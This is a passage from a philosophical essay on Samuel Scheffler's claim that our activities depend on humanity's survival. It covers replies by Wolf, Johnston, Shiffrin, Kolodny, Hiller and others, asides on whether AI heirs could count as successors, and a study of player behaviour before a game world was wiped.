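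A simpler explanation for Scheffler's prediction that the meal would be less rewarding is that the last generation might be mourning humanity. A man whose wife died last week may find that food tastes of nothing, but this doesn't show that the value of food depended on her being alive. Metz thinks that our attachment to humanity, not our contribution to its future well-being, gives us reason to abhor its end, while Frankfurt suspects that natural selection gave us the desire for it to continue. Either could explain why people would enjoy an excellent dinner less, without implying that the dinner had become less worth eating.

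Scheffler might appeal here to his conservatism about value, the view that valuing something is conceptually close to wanting it to last. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, notes that Scheffler words his claims about what our reactions reveal cautiously, and thinks that in his printed reply to Shiffrin he seems to retreat from treating this conservatism as fundamental to those reactions. Even without that retreat, the view partly supports Frankfurt. People who grieve because there will be no more music after them must still think music is worth having, since they would have no reason to mind if it had stopped mattering to them.

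So Scheffler's argument suggests background dependence but does not establish it. That would take a case in which nothing specific was missing, grief was not distorting anyone's judgment, and the activity was still worth less. The solitary dinner was supposed to be such a case, but people who begin with different intuitions still disagree after considering it.

Some activities would still matter on either view, including friendship and the relief of pain, which Scheffler lists as exceptions. These exceptions are evidence against his boldest claim, that the idea of things mattering would lose its secure place, because people who still cared about a friend's pain would need that idea every day. Reading, listening to music and eating well would keep most of their value if Frankfurt is right. They would keep some of it on Scheffler's milder statements too, because there he says only that they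 might be less fulfilling.

Without a human future, new novels and compositions would lose whatever part of their value depended on later audiences, and that part would vary a good deal from one artist to another. A song for a friend's birthday would lose almost nothing. Frankfurt's argument applies much less to a composer who mainly hopes that people will still be playing her symphony in two hundred years. AI heirs could help her if their playing it could count as what she hoped for.

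## Whether extinction gives us reason to stop caring: Wolf's objection

Frankfurt describes what the last generation might still find satisfying, while Susan Wolf, a moral philosopher who also commented on Scheffler's lectures, asks what it would have reason to do. Even if Scheffler is right about how miserable an infertile world would be, it would not follow that anyone there had good reason to stop working, playing music or looking after other people.

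According to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), a blogger's reading notes on the commentaries, Wolf begins her essay *The Significance of Doomsday* by agreeing with Scheffler that our confidence in humanity's survival plays an enormous role in how we understand our activities. She is cautious about predicting how people would react, and admits that she can't fully separate how we would act from how we should. She also allows that committed hedonists might lose interest in their pleasures, though she thinks the social nature of value could explain this.

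Wolf disagrees with Scheffler about how people should respond after the initial shock. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she expects the news to disorient people at first but sees no good reason why they should not eventually "snap out of it". They would still have time and reason to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

### Care, comfort and work for the living

Wolf's most persuasive example is caring for and comforting other people. If a man in the infertile world breaks his hip, it hurts as much as it would today, and his neighbour has the same reason to call an ambulance and sit with him. Scheffler agrees that relief from severe pain would still matter, but Wolf makes the stronger claim that people who spent their time on such care would have meaningful lives. She agrees with Scheffler that they would not be happy. She also suggests that people might feel a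 new solidarity with strangers, because everyone would face the same prospect.

But care cannot be the only thing that remains worthwhile. The neighbour helps the man with the broken hip so that the man can get back to his life. If nothing in that life were worth doing except helping others with broken hips, it would be hard to say what the help was for. So Wolf's argument works only if some of the goods Frankfurt defends, such as music and conversation, also remain worthwhile. She seems to accept this, since she includes beauty and wisdom in her list.

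Wolf thinks artists and scholars might give up but probably wouldn't, because many of them hope only to contribute something small to their own generation. How far this is true depends on the work. Scheffler imagines a political philosopher who loses confidence in writing another article on how to interpret John Rawls's difference principle, the rule that inequalities must benefit the worst off. His loss of confidence would make sense if he saw the article as one step in a debate that would take another century. But the last generation would also have to decide who gets care from the few remaining nurses, and an article on how to do this fairly might be more useful than anything he had written before.

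The phrase "snap out of it" makes recovery sound easier than it would be. Bereaved people usually do recover, but it helps them to live among others whose lives are going on as before. In an infertile world, the last primary school would close, then the last secondary school, and every few years something else would remind people of what was happening. Scheffler could reasonably say that many of them would never recover. That would be a serious reply to Wolf's claim that people *could* recover, but it would not show that their despair was justified, because the man with the broken hip would still need an ambulance even if his neighbour were in despair.

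### Alvy Singer's homework

Wolf and Scheffler draw opposite lessons from nine-year-old Alvy Singer, who worries that the universe is expanding. His mother tells him that Brooklyn is not expanding. Mark Johnston, reviewing Scheffler's book in Boston Review, distinguishes between people who are demoralised because they are living in the last days and those who are demoralised because there will be a last day at all. Alvy is in the second group, and most of us laugh at him. The philosopher David Edmonds (2025) is similarly untroubled that the sun will run out of fuel in a few billion years, remarking in *Thought experiment 13* that this isn't stopping him from writing his article.

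The joke leads to a dilemma. If humanity's eventual end makes what we do pointless, then Alvy is right to give up his homework. If it doesn't, it is unclear why an earlier end would. Wolf, who thinks of human beings as rational, is troubled that we react so differently to the two prospects. She concludes that we should respond to an early end more as we already respond to a late one. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the universe were going to end soon after his natural lifespan. He says that humanity must survive for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after our deaths.

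The dilemma does not immediately defeat Scheffler, because timing often affects what we have reason to do. If you are going to leave a garden eventually, planting an apple tree there is sensible when you have twenty years left but silly when you are leaving next week. Scheffler still has to explain what the extra time contributes, and the answer depends on when extinction would come.

Suppose that humanity will end in 80 years, when Alvy is 89. This is a little sooner than in the infertility scenario. Trisel (2004) estimates that if births stopped now, humanity would die out in 110 to 120 years, the maximum lifespan of someone alive today. Some activities would clearly suffer. The forester would never get timber from his 150-year oaks, and the composer would not have the listeners he hoped for in two centuries. But Alvy would still need to read and do arithmetic for eight decades, and if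 births had stopped, his generation would have to run the hospitals and waterworks for everyone older. Homework is therefore a poor example for Scheffler, because it mainly serves Alvy's own future.

With 800 years left, or about 27 generations, the forester could expect five crops of oak, and the composer could expect her two centuries of listeners and six more. Very few people now have projects that need longer. But 800 years with a known end is not indefinitely long, so by Scheffler's formula something might still be missing. He could say that Alvy's homework would be slightly less worthwhile, which is hard to believe. Or he could say that 800 years is enough, but then he would have to explain what the later centuries had added to the value of the homework.

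If humanity lasted 8 billion years rather than 800, far more people could live, and some people would think that much better. Scheffler reports in a footnote that the philosopher James Lenman disagrees. Lenman thinks that since humans will go extinct at some point, it makes no difference from an impersonal standpoint whether this happens sooner or later, although each generation has good reasons of its own to prefer later. Whoever is right, the extra billions of years give Alvy no further reason to learn fractions.

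Scheffler doesn't have to name the exact year in which homework becomes pointless, just as some men are bald even though there is no exact number of hairs at which baldness begins. But we know that baldness depends on the number of hairs, and that growing oaks for timber depends on having enough years for them to mature. If the claim is that human activities in general need a future as their background, nobody has said what that future has to be long enough for.

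The timing of extinction also affects how we should feel about it, for a reason unrelated to later generations. Trisel points out that extinction within a few months would justify distress because it would cut our own lives short. He then asks whether we should be anguished about an extinction that comes long after we and the people we love have died. If part of our alarm at an early extinction is about our own deaths, that part gives us little evidence about whether our activities need successors.

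### Does each generation borrow its value from the next?

Johnston's main objection in Boston Review is that Scheffler's view threatens to turn human history into a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. Such a scheme collapses when there are no more new investors, and eventually there will be no more new human generations.

Johnston starts from what he calls the weaker claim, that things matter now only if humanity has a future. He doubts that anyone can accept this and stop there, because not every future would help. He imagines a future in which Mafia-like families fight across the galaxy, and another in which people do nothing except take part in reality shows. He would find these at least as demoralising as no future at all. This leads to a stronger claim, that people can live value-laden lives only if some later people do so as well. ("Value-laden"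 is Scheffler's term for lives full of things that people value and pursue.) Johnston then reasons backwards:

1. People live value-laden lives only if some people after them live value-laden lives.
2. Humanity will end, so there will be a last generation, with nobody after it.
3. So the last generation will not live value-laden lives.
4. So the generation before it will not either, and so on back to the first human beings.

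He compares this to a remark he heard at a dinner party, where a mother said that nobody can flourish without having children who flourish. If there are ever last human beings, they will be childless, so her rule would mean that they cannot flourish, that their parents cannot flourish, and that nobody ever has, unless the succession of children never ends. Johnston rejects the conclusions of both arguments. He thinks the stronger claim must be false and that Scheffler's weaker claim is false too.

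Scheffler could accept the weaker claim alone, as he had to in the case of the solitary dinner. This avoids the collapse but makes the claim less attractive, because it then implies that how later people live does not matter. The woman who restores church organs would not be reassured that people will live in her town in 2200 if they are going to burn the organs for firewood. She wants successors who care about something she would recognise as worthwhile.

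A better reply is that the last generation would still have some value in their lives. Scheffler allows that friendship and relief from pain would matter to them. If so, the third step of Johnston's argument is false, and no loss of value passes back to earlier generations. But Scheffler can't make this reply while insisting that nothing can matter unless humanity has a future. Johnston's own solution goes further. He lists eating, dancing, talking, making love, raising children and telling stories, and says the joy they bring is "self-standing", meaning that it is appropriate whatever happens later. He adds the value of helping people in distress now, much as Wolf does. If there has already been plenty of such joy, human life has been worthwhile however it ends.

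Someone who agrees with Johnston about joy can still think that later generations add something to the value of earlier lives. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation's life has 60 units of value that do not depend on the future, plus 40 per cent of the value of the next generation's life. The last generation then has 60 units, the one before it has 84 (60 plus 40 per cent of 60), and the two before that have 93.6 and 97.44. The total approaches 100 as we go further back. In general, if *s* is the value that does not depend on the future and *d* is the fraction, below one, that a generation gains from the next, the total approaches *s*/(1 − *d*). It is zero for everyone only if *s* is zero, and in that case human history would be a Ponzi scheme.

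On this model Alvy would be wrong to worry about the expanding universe, since he would lose far less than a millionth of a unit from an end 27 generations away. The last generation would have reason to feel the loss of 40 units in this example, but no reason to give up on the other 60. The model is only arithmetic, so we can't use it to work out which activities have a self-standing part. But it does show that a view between Scheffler's boldest statement and Johnston's is consistent.

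However, this consistency would work against Scheffler's hope that seeing how much we depend on later generations will make us more willing to protect them. If the dependence fades this quickly, it gives us little reason to care what happens after the next three or four generations. Johnston makes a similar point about self-interest. Someone who wants a human future only so that his own life keeps its meaning might find terrible global warming acceptable if it came late enough.

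### Whether the last lives could be as good as people expected

Wolf leaves open how good life could be for people who did recover. Timmerman argues in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* that for many of them it could be as good as they had ever expected. He assumes that society doesn't collapse, because nobody doubts that mass violence would be bad for people, and asks what difference it should make simply to know that there will be no later generations.

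Timmerman accepts that extinction would undermine projects meant mainly for people who do not yet exist, such as much cancer research, but denies that it should undermine projects for people already alive. His example is Alice, an artist working on an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests will not discuss it with anyone else. While she is carving, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will see the sculpture and enjoy it exactly as much as she expected, so Timmerman thinks she would be wrong to consider it less valuable.

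Alice's case is fairer to Scheffler than Frankfurt's contented painter, because it keeps the audience the same. As with the amateur quartet, only the end of a tradition or background dependence could make the sculpture worth less. Timmerman admits reasonable people could disagree about this, but it is hard to see what Alice's guests would be missing. Her work was never going to influence another sculptor, and she was content with that when she took the job.

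Timmerman then defends what he calls the Compensation Thesis. Suppose a young cancer researcher reasonably expects her whole life to have a certain amount of value. When she learns that humanity is ending, she sees that her research will contribute less than she thought. She is compensated if she takes up new projects that bring the total back to what she had expected, or above it. Timmerman argues, for four reasons, that most people could do this, provided they had many years left and about as many people were alive as now.

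- Most people already work mainly for the living. Even the most common jobs in each income bracket in the United States seem to be of this kind. But people also have projects outside their jobs, and for many the largest is having children, which would no longer be possible.
- The crisis would create new work worth doing. People would need therapists and help with changing careers, and more families would probably want to adopt.
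- The living could stop making sacrifices for later generations. They could drive inefficient cars and water as many golf courses as they liked. This depends on Timmerman's assumption that no sentient life remains on earth after the last human. If rhinos and elephants would still be here, people would have reason to leave them somewhere to live. The youngest people would also need a bearable climate for another century.
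- There would still be plenty of valuable projects available, above all fighting poverty. When Timmerman wrote, more than a billion people were living in extreme poverty. If one cancer researcher resigns, someone about as good will probably replace her, but charities are short of money, and he thinks a person with even a moderate income to spare could save hundreds of lives.

One objection to the last of these is that the researcher could give to charity now. If doing so would make her life better than cancer research does, she is already missing out, and it seems odd to credit extinction with the improvement. Timmerman answers with the story of a family that spends years preparing to visit the Louvre, but the museum burns down the night before their visit. They go cycling and visit Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than they would have had at the Louvre. They could have chosen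 that holiday anyway, but without the fire they wouldn't have, so in that respect the fire was good for them.

That seems right about the family, but it also shows that the people who could most easily make up for the loss are those who had been doing something less worthwhile than they might have. A researcher whose work on a distant cure was the best thing she could do has nothing better to move to. Timmerman's thesis is also about the value of whole lives, while Scheffler's is about the value of activities, so the research could become almost worthless even if the researcher's life went as well as she had hoped. Even if Timmerman is right, later people may still be necessary for particular projects, but losing those projects need not ruin anyone's life. Scheffler doubts that people would find equally meaningful things to do, and Timmerman replies that they ought to try.

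Timmerman thinks the last generation would still have good reason to lament, even if none of them was worse off overall. One reason is impartial. If we confidently expected good lives to begin on another planet in 2030, and then learned that a black hole would destroy the planet first, we should be sorry, although our own lives would be no worse. The other reason is that some people's plans would fail. A man who turned down jobs and saved for years because he wanted to be a father would have prepared for nothing, and he could mourn that even if he later found a different life that was just as good. So the sorrow in Scheffler's scenarios can be appropriate without showing that anyone's work or pleasures have lost their value.

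### Projects that aim to improve lives

In his later book *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) argues that some of our strongest reasons for caring about humanity's future come from our attachment to things we already value. In *On value dependence and meliorative projects*, Rulli (2021) replies by comparing humanity to a person with only a short time to live. Such a person can still find a lot of value in the time left, and Rulli asks why humanity should be different.

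The comparison seems to fail in one respect, because other people will outlive the dying person but nobody will outlive the last generation. The dying person can write letters to her grandchildren or finish a book for them. In a summary on her *Research* page, Rulli answers that the last people could leave a legacy too, because there is "a world of value beyond our own existence". The last foresters might, for example, plant a wood for the animals that would live in it. This would not help a novelist much, since a novel needs readers. But some projects could still have value after the last human dies, even without human successors. Whether AI heirs could be part of that world of value depends on what they were like.

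Rulli also discusses meliorative projects, which aim to make people's lives better, such as cancer research and building bridges that can withstand earthquakes. She agrees with Scheffler that such projects are useful to future generations only if there are future generations, but she denies that this gives us a reason to want those generations to exist. Similarly, a fire brigade is valuable because buildings catch fire, but nobody would build more wooden houses just to make the brigade useful.

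If Rulli is right, the cancer researcher can't complain that future patients will go without a treatment, because there won't be any patients. She wanted fewer people to suffer from cancer, and if humanity dies out, no one later will. This is a grim way for her wish to come true, and she may be sorry not to have made the discovery herself. By the same reasoning, it would be perverse to design AI heirs that could fall ill merely to give medical research a purpose again. Rulli still agrees with Scheffler that we care about humanity's survival and that many of our activities presuppose it. She disputes only whether the usefulness of these activities is a further reason to want humanity to survive.

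### When the reasons remain but the will is gone

Suppose that Scheffler's prediction comes true and people do not recover as Wolf hopes. They know they still have reasons to act, but they can hardly bring themselves to do so. Some activities would still keep nearly all their value, because they mainly benefit someone other than the person doing them. A nurse who has stopped caring about her work can still relieve a patient's pain. A teacher who dreads the morning can still teach the youngest children to read, which they will need for the rest of their lives. Growing food, keeping the water clean and settling disputes fairly would also be justified until very near the end. Wolf's case is strongest for activities like these, and it does not depend on people feeling any better.

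Activities that people do for their own enjoyment are more fragile, because they lose much of their value when they stop being enjoyable. The four amateurs would still have reason to meet on Thursday, since the pleasure might come back and probably won't if they stay at home. Art made for other people is somewhat less fragile, because a novelist who hated writing may still delight her living readers, as long as there are enough of them.

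Other projects would lose their justification even if people's spirits never sank. They include growing oaks for timber, working on a cure that is more than a century away, and training the last apprentices to train apprentices of their own. A forester who cheerfully went on planting for timber in the infertile world would be making a mistake unless someone other than humans would use the wood.

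## What our concern for the future is a concern for: Shiffrin, Kolodny and later critics

If beings other than humans came to use the forester's oaks, whether he could take comfort in this would depend on what he was hoping for when he planted them. He may have wanted the wood itself to last, or somebody to go on caring about woods. Scheffler thinks the collective afterlife matters to us in its own right, as well as for the sake of our activities. Seana Shiffrin, in her commentary, looks more closely at what we want to continue. Niko Kolodny asks, at the end of an essay mainly about death, whether we want this continuation for our own sakes.

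### Preserving quartets or preserving valuing

Shiffrin broadly accepts the afterlife conjecture, according to a blogger's reading notes on the two essays, *Kolodny, Niko* (2014). Frankfurt and Wolf, by contrast, argue that much would keep its value. Shiffrin questions Scheffler's conservatism, the idea that we want the things we value to last and are dismayed when they won't. She suggests that we would be dismayed by a more general loss, the end of the human practice of valuing things and acting on reasons.

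Two imaginary futures show the difference. In one, nobody in 2300 plays string quartets, but people have invented other kinds of music, which they practise hard and argue about. In the other, a machine that cares about nothing plays Haydn perfectly in an empty hall for ever. Quartets survive only in the second future, yet most music lovers would probably find it bleaker. If so, it matters more to them that someone values music than that quartets last.

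Shiffrin also points out that some valuable things ought to end, and she counts our own lives among them. Cholbi's example is childhood, a valuable stage of life that it would be misguided to prolong for ever. To explain our dismay, Scheffler needs the claim that anyone who values a thing wants to preserve it, and childhood is a counterexample. Cholbi distinguishes this claim from its converse, that anyone who wants to preserve a thing values it. The converse is hard to deny, since a person who campaigned to save a chapel but saw no value in it would baffle us.

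Shiffrin thinks doomsday is so dispiriting because valuable things would end "for no reason or for bad reasons", rather than because of the pain we can feel when new values replace old ones. A village choir may disband because its members have sung everything they wanted to sing, and they may feel sad without thinking that anything has gone wrong. They would feel differently if a flood destroyed their hall halfway through rehearsals. In *The Importance of a Good Ending*, Johansson (2015) makes the related suggestion that Scheffler has underestimated how much a good ending matters.

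Both of Scheffler's scenarios end humanity for no reason, so we can't learn from them how people would feel about an ending they had chosen and prepared for over centuries. If people would be much calmer about that, part of what they dread is being interrupted. But it is hard to say what a good ending for humanity would be, because activities like making music and trying to understand the past are never finished.

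Shiffrin then asks whether we want to belong to human history or to any history of rational beings who value things. She would find human extinction less troubling if another rational species with values came after us and "appreciated what we valued and why". Scheffler expected only some consolation from a new species of nonhuman persons. But he does not think just any human successors would do. Berel Dov Lerner, reviewing the book in *Philosophy in Review*, quotes him as conceding that things might be different if we thought our successors would be "thoroughly and irredeemably depraved".

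We seem to want some connection with whoever does the valuing after us, which may be why Shiffrin's species has to appreciate what *we* valued. A species that understood what we had cared about would have that connection. If we only wanted valuing to go on somewhere, a thriving civilisation in another galaxy would be enough, even if it never heard of us, but that would be little comfort in the infertile world.

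Another of Shiffrin's examples suggests that a connection with the future matters more to us than one with the past. She imagines that aliens created us very recently and left evidence of a long human history that never happened. Discovering this would be unsettling, but she thinks it would not be nearly as bad as discovering we had no future. One explanation is that we could still pass on the things we cared about, wherever they came from.

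### Whether we would choose humanity's survival over our own

Scheffler claims that in one specific sense our own survival matters less to us than humanity's. Hardly anyone ever has to choose between them, so Kolodny has to explain what it would mean to be more strongly motivated to secure one than the other. According to the reading notes, he says we are more strongly motivated to secure humanity's survival if, given the choice, we would sincerely see ourselves as having stronger reasons to choose it, without needing a special argument to persuade us. He thinks we do care more about humanity in this sense. Someone could agree and still save himself if he faced the choice, just as a smoker can see that he has stronger reasons to stop and keep smoking.

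Kolodny then suggests that the concern may ultimately be egoistic. This is compatible with what he has just said, since a woman might see stronger reasons to save humanity precisely because her own remaining years would be empty without it. Wolf and Frankfurt raised a similar point about self-regarding reasons. According to Johnston, Scheffler replied that the word "egoism" doesn't matter much.

That may be true of how strongly people care, but it is less true of what would satisfy them. A novelist who wants readers in the next century so that her writing has a point can accept any readers who would give it one, but if she cares about the people of that century themselves, she cannot so easily accept substitutes.

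If she has an hour to live and will never write again, but still minds whether humanity survives, she can't just be protecting her motivation to write. An egoist could still say that she is protecting the meaning of the life she has already led. But he could say much the same about almost any concern for other people, so we learn little about her concern from his explanation.

Hiller discusses an older example of the same difficulty. In the story, Abraham Lincoln stops his coach to rescue some struggling pigs and says he did it for himself, because leaving them would have bothered him all day. The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that leaving the pigs would not have bothered Lincoln unless he already cared about them. Similarly, the end of humanity might empty our lives only because we already care about humanity.

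Hiller is less convinced. Lincoln might have been happy to take a pill that removed his feeling for pigs, and if so, he did not value them very deeply. We could imagine offering the last generation such a pill. Unlike Scheffler's drug, it would leave them knowing that humanity was ending but stop them minding. Someone who refused it would probably care about more than her own peace of mind.

The choice between humanity's survival and our own also depends on what a longer life would be worth. Scheffler argues that an endless life would not be a life of value, because valuing requires stages of life, the risk of loss, and limited time. If he is right, we would give up very little by choosing humanity's future over our own immortality. Kolodny answers that a life could have infinitely many stages, that immortals could still suffer losses and injuries, and that things other than time can be scarce.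 An immortal who missed a unique opportunity might regret it forever. At most, he thinks, Scheffler has shown that immortals might not have *human* values. Similarly, AI heirs that never aged might not have human values, but their immortality alone would not show that nothing could matter to them.

### Apples, oranges and future generations

Scheffler cites the contrast between our calm about ordinary mortality and our horror at the infertility scenario as evidence that humanity's future matters more to us than our own survival. Hiller thinks this comparison involves a fallacy, which he explains with invented numbers.

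Suppose a world in which present people and new generations both go on indefinitely has a value to us of 11,000. If present people die but new generations continue, as we now expect, the value is 10,000. If present people die and no new generations come, it is 100. Losing our own indefinite survival then lowers the value by 1,000, and losing future generations lowers it by a further 9,900. We therefore seem to value future generations almost ten times as much as our own indefinite survival.

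This works only if the value of having two goods is the sum of their separate values. Hiller gives an example in which that assumption fails. Someone treks through a desert without water, carrying a dozen apples and a dozen oranges. If she eats all the fruit, the value is 110. If the apples go bad, the oranges will keep her alive, and the value is 100. If she loses both, she dies, and the value is 0. By subtraction, the apples are worth 10 and the oranges 100. But the apples alone would also have kept her alive, so having only apples could also be worth 100.

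| What she loses | Value before | Value after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples, while she still has oranges | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| Oranges, when the apples have already gone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Oranges, while she still has apples | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| Apples, when the oranges have already gone | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose a woman has only apples and oranges to eat. Losing the oranges is a loss of 10 if she still has apples, and 100 if she doesn't. Losing whichever fruit is left is a disaster because she then has nothing to eat, so the size of the loss is not evidence that this fruit was better than the other.

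In Scheffler's comparison, we already lack indefinite survival, because we know that we are mortal. The infertility scenario takes away future generations as well. To find out which we value more, we would need to know the value of a world in which everyone now alive lived on indefinitely but nobody new was ever born. That value could be 200 or 10,500 without changing any of the three numbers in Hiller's first set. If it were 10,500, we would value our own indefinite survival more than future generations.

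Hiller suspects that many people would choose that world over the present one. He admits that this is a guess and that some might refuse because they expect an endless life to become tedious.

One objection is that fruit is valuable only as a means, while people are valuable for their own sakes, so the values of present and future people might add up even if the values of apples and oranges don't. Hiller replies that this difference may even help his case. We would not think it a tragedy if different people were born in the next century instead of the ones who would otherwise have been born, as long as there were as many of them and their lives were as good. But we would not accept a similar exchange for the people we know and love.

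His example also fits many of the projects that Scheffler discusses. A cancer researcher who lived indefinitely could finish the work herself, and a composer whose contemporaries never died would still have listeners in two hundred years. For these purposes, present people who lived on could substitute for future generations, as apples can substitute for oranges. AI heirs might be another substitute. If people in the succession scenario were fairly calm about the end of humanity, it would not follow that humanity had mattered little to them, since they would still have AI heirs as a substitute.

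Johnston also objects that a necessary condition of valuing things need not matter more to us than the things we value. Nobody could value anything without oxygen or the Big Bang, but it would be absurd to conclude that the Big Bang matters more to us than our families. He proposes a fairer test, in which everyone he knows and cares about belongs to an infertile tribe that makes up half of humanity. He must choose between saving its present members and securing a few further generations of strangers, and he does not know what he would do.

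Altshuler thinks our calm about death shows only that we have adapted to it. We choose projects that suit people who will live about eighty years and can pass on unfinished work. The proper comparison would be with beings who had always been immortal and suddenly learned they would die. If one of them had set out to record the extinction of every star, the news would ruin his project. These objections are all consistent with our caring about future people, perhaps a great deal, but they remove the main support for saying that we care about them more than about ourselves.

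### Natural selection, traces and attachment

Frankfurt doubts that our desire for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler implies. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he suggests that the desire's significance may be little more than the fact that "natural selection has ensured that we have those desires".

Explaining where a desire came from does not settle what it is a desire for. Natural selection presumably explains why parents love their children, but they love the children themselves, not the survival of their genes. So Frankfurt's suggestion does not show that our concern for humanity is selfish, though it makes our horror at extinction weaker evidence that our activities need a human future, since we might feel that horror even if they did not.

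It is also hard to see how natural selection could have favoured people who worried about the fate of the whole species, since our distant ancestors could do nothing about it. Selection more plausibly favoured people who cared about their children and their group, and some of their descendants later extended that care to humanity through reflection. If so, people might also extend it beyond humanity.

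Altshuler gives a more detailed account of how the concern could be self-regarding. He says people want to leave traces of themselves, and he agrees with the philosopher Robert Nozick that these should express something about who we were, which nail clippings would not. He combines this with Derek Parfit's view that survival is a matter of degree. Parfit thought survival consists in connections between earlier and later experiences, such as memories and the carrying out of intentions. Death breaks the most direct of these connections, but later people may still remember us or act on our advice. Altshuler concludes that a novelist survives a little when her book gives someone a thought years after her death, which can only happen if there are still people to read it.

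The political thinker Hans Morgenthau, whom Altshuler discusses in his later essay, put forward a similar idea in 1961. He wrote that people who no longer believed in immortal souls were trying to secure the immortality of the world they left behind. He thought nuclear war would deprive them of this too, because the idea of fame would disappear and historians would have nothing to report.

Many philosophers reject Parfit's view of survival. Altshuler replies that his own explanation could be correct even if they are right, because people might want to live on through their work even though they can't. The wish would be irrational, but it could still be the source of their concern. This reply defends the psychological claim but somewhat weakens the afterlife dependence thesis as a claim about value. If later readers would not really have kept the novelist alive, their absence does not deprive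 her of any survival.

In the later essay, Altshuler says that future people don't have to remember us for us to survive through them, as long as they care about some of the things we care about. This condition seems too weak. People in 2300 who enjoy chess will probably enjoy it whether or not a particular player of today ever learned the rules, so it is hard to see how their enjoyment could be a form of his survival. A chess teacher whose pupils went on to teach others has a better claim to survive in this way.

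Someone who expects to be forgotten may also dread the infertility scenario. Altshuler allows that we may have other reasons to value the collective afterlife, and that Scheffler would be right to deny that we care about future generations only because we want to be immortal. A person might even want to be remembered because she already cares about the people who would remember her.

Cholbi finds a milder form of self-regard in Scheffler's own view. Scheffler says that if people with values like ours live on after us, the future is "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Cholbi takes this to mean that we hope later people will help complete our life stories, a hope he finds "strangely egoistic". He thinks that people who do not see their lives as stories could still want humanity to continue, simply because the world would contain more good lives. They would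 lose this reason if the later lives were going to be miserable.

Metz explains this concern by our attachment to humanity's flourishing, which he argues gives our lives a large part of their meaning. He takes Scheffler to hold that much of that meaning comes instead from contributing to the well-being of later people. An old man in a nursing home may have nothing left to contribute and may never have worked for posterity, but he can still be attached to humanity, much as a football supporter can be devoted to a club without ever having played for it. On Metz's account, this attachment explains why the man would dread the infertility scenario, even though it would take little from him if only contribution counted.

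This also avoids the reply that people can do good for the living instead, because helping their neighbours does not save what they are attached to. But it supports only part of Scheffler's view, since a man's life might have less meaning because humanity was ending while his dinners and conversations remained as good as ever.

People may also be less attached to humanity than Metz supposes. Hiller notes that economists and psychologists generally find that people heavily discount benefits to future generations, and that our treatment of the climate suggests the same. But the psychologist Erik Erikson argued that many people, especially later in life, develop a deeper concern for the generations after them, which he called "generativity". Hiller cites later evidence for this idea and concludes that the evidence overall is mixed.

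### Which successors would satisfy us

In *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, Blumenthal-Barby asks how far from "humanity" our successors could be and still console us. She has human enhancement in mind, but her question applies equally to AI heirs. The answer depends on which of these concerns we have.

For Shiffrin, successors would have to be rational, have values, and understand what we valued and why. They would not have to be human or keep up all our traditions. A robot that nursed the last people without valuing anything would not qualify. Cholbi's impersonal reason requires successors with good lives. If experiences are what make a life good, these successors must be able to have them, but they need not know anything about us.

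If the concern is self-regarding, as Kolodny suggests, a successor only has to do whatever would keep a person's own activities worthwhile, which might mean reading her novels or finishing her research. How the successor's life went would matter only if it affected her work. Someone who only wanted to *feel* that her work had a point would not need a successor, because falsely believing that there would be one would be enough.

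On Altshuler's account, successors must respond to the traces we leave. He thinks other animals would be a weak replacement for people because they would not remember us or respond to anything individual about our lives. Human successors would not be enough in themselves either, because he thinks that if our culture died out and a different one replaced it, the result would look very much like the doomsday scenario. It seems to follow that AI heirs who read our books and built on our ideas could satisfy this concern better than humans who had no interest in either.

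Frankfurt's explanation does not make clear which heirs would satisfy us. That depends on what we desire now, whatever the desire's origin. Even if it began as concern for offspring, it need not require biological descendants, since adoptive parents love children who are not related to them.

Metz's account is the most demanding, because we do not usually accept replacements for the things we are attached to. A supporter whose club folds is not consoled by the success of another club that plays the same way. Yet a club can replace all its players and remain the same club, and humanity has already replaced all its members many times. AI heirs could therefore satisfy someone attached to humanity only if the AIs had joined humanity, as an adopted child joins a family.

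## How people act when they expect an ending

The afterlife conjecture is a prediction, so evidence about how people behave should bear on it, though Scheffler himself relied on a novel. Hiller says that how much we value future generations compared with present ones is an empirical question, and he credits Frankfurt with a similar concern. Researchers cannot observe how people would react to universal infertility, so they study smaller endings and use questionnaires.

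### The novel and the film

*The Children of Men* is weak evidence about how real people would react, because P. D. James chose to make her characters listless. If readers find this believable, that shows how they expect people to react, and the conjecture is itself an expectation about how people would react.

Nevil Shute imagined the end differently in *On the Beach* (1957), in which people in Melbourne wait for the fallout from a nuclear war that has already killed everyone in the northern hemisphere. One couple plan a garden they won't live to see, and a young woman takes classes in shorthand and typing. Shute's characters have only months left, and some of them may be in denial. But if James's novel counts as evidence for the conjecture, Shute's should count against it.

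Even within James's story, it is hard to tell what causes the collapse. The hoarding that Hiller points out has nothing to do with meaning, and people in an ageing country with too few nurses might hoard too, even if they were sure humanity would last another million years. James's characters don't have Scheffler's caregiver robots, so we can't learn from her book how much of the misery would remain if they did.

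The narrator's failure to enjoy his books and wine is better evidence for Scheffler's view, because a shortage of nurses would not explain it. But the narrator also has private reasons for gloom. Years earlier he accidentally ran over and killed his small daughter, and his marriage broke down.

Hiller's point about the continued fighting in the film is less convincing, because one baby does not give humanity a secure future, and a war can continue after its cause is gone. Hiller sets both points aside, and his main argument, against adding up separate values, does not depend on them.

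### The last days of a game world

Before releasing the online medieval fantasy game *ArcheAge*, the Korean company XLGames ran a series of trials, and at the end of each it deleted every character and everything the players had built or earned. Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, analysed the complete logs of the fourth trial, which ran for about eleven weeks from December 2011. The logs cover 81,174 players and about 275 million actions.

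Players as a whole did not change their behavior dramatically as the end approached. Spending stayed fairly steady, although the researchers had expected players to spend their money before it became worthless. The researchers suggest that spending did not rise because players need time to enjoy what they buy.

Changes appeared when the researchers compared each player's last day with that player's own earlier average. They counted an action as unusual if its frequency was more than two standard deviations above or below that average. Of the 22,945 players who had logged in on at least five days, about 41 per cent had at least one unusual action on their last day. Among players who stayed until the end, levelling up, changing abilities, and accepting and completing quests were among the actions most likely to fall. Sending and receiving mail, exchanging items and forming parties (small temporary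 groups) were among those most likely to rise.

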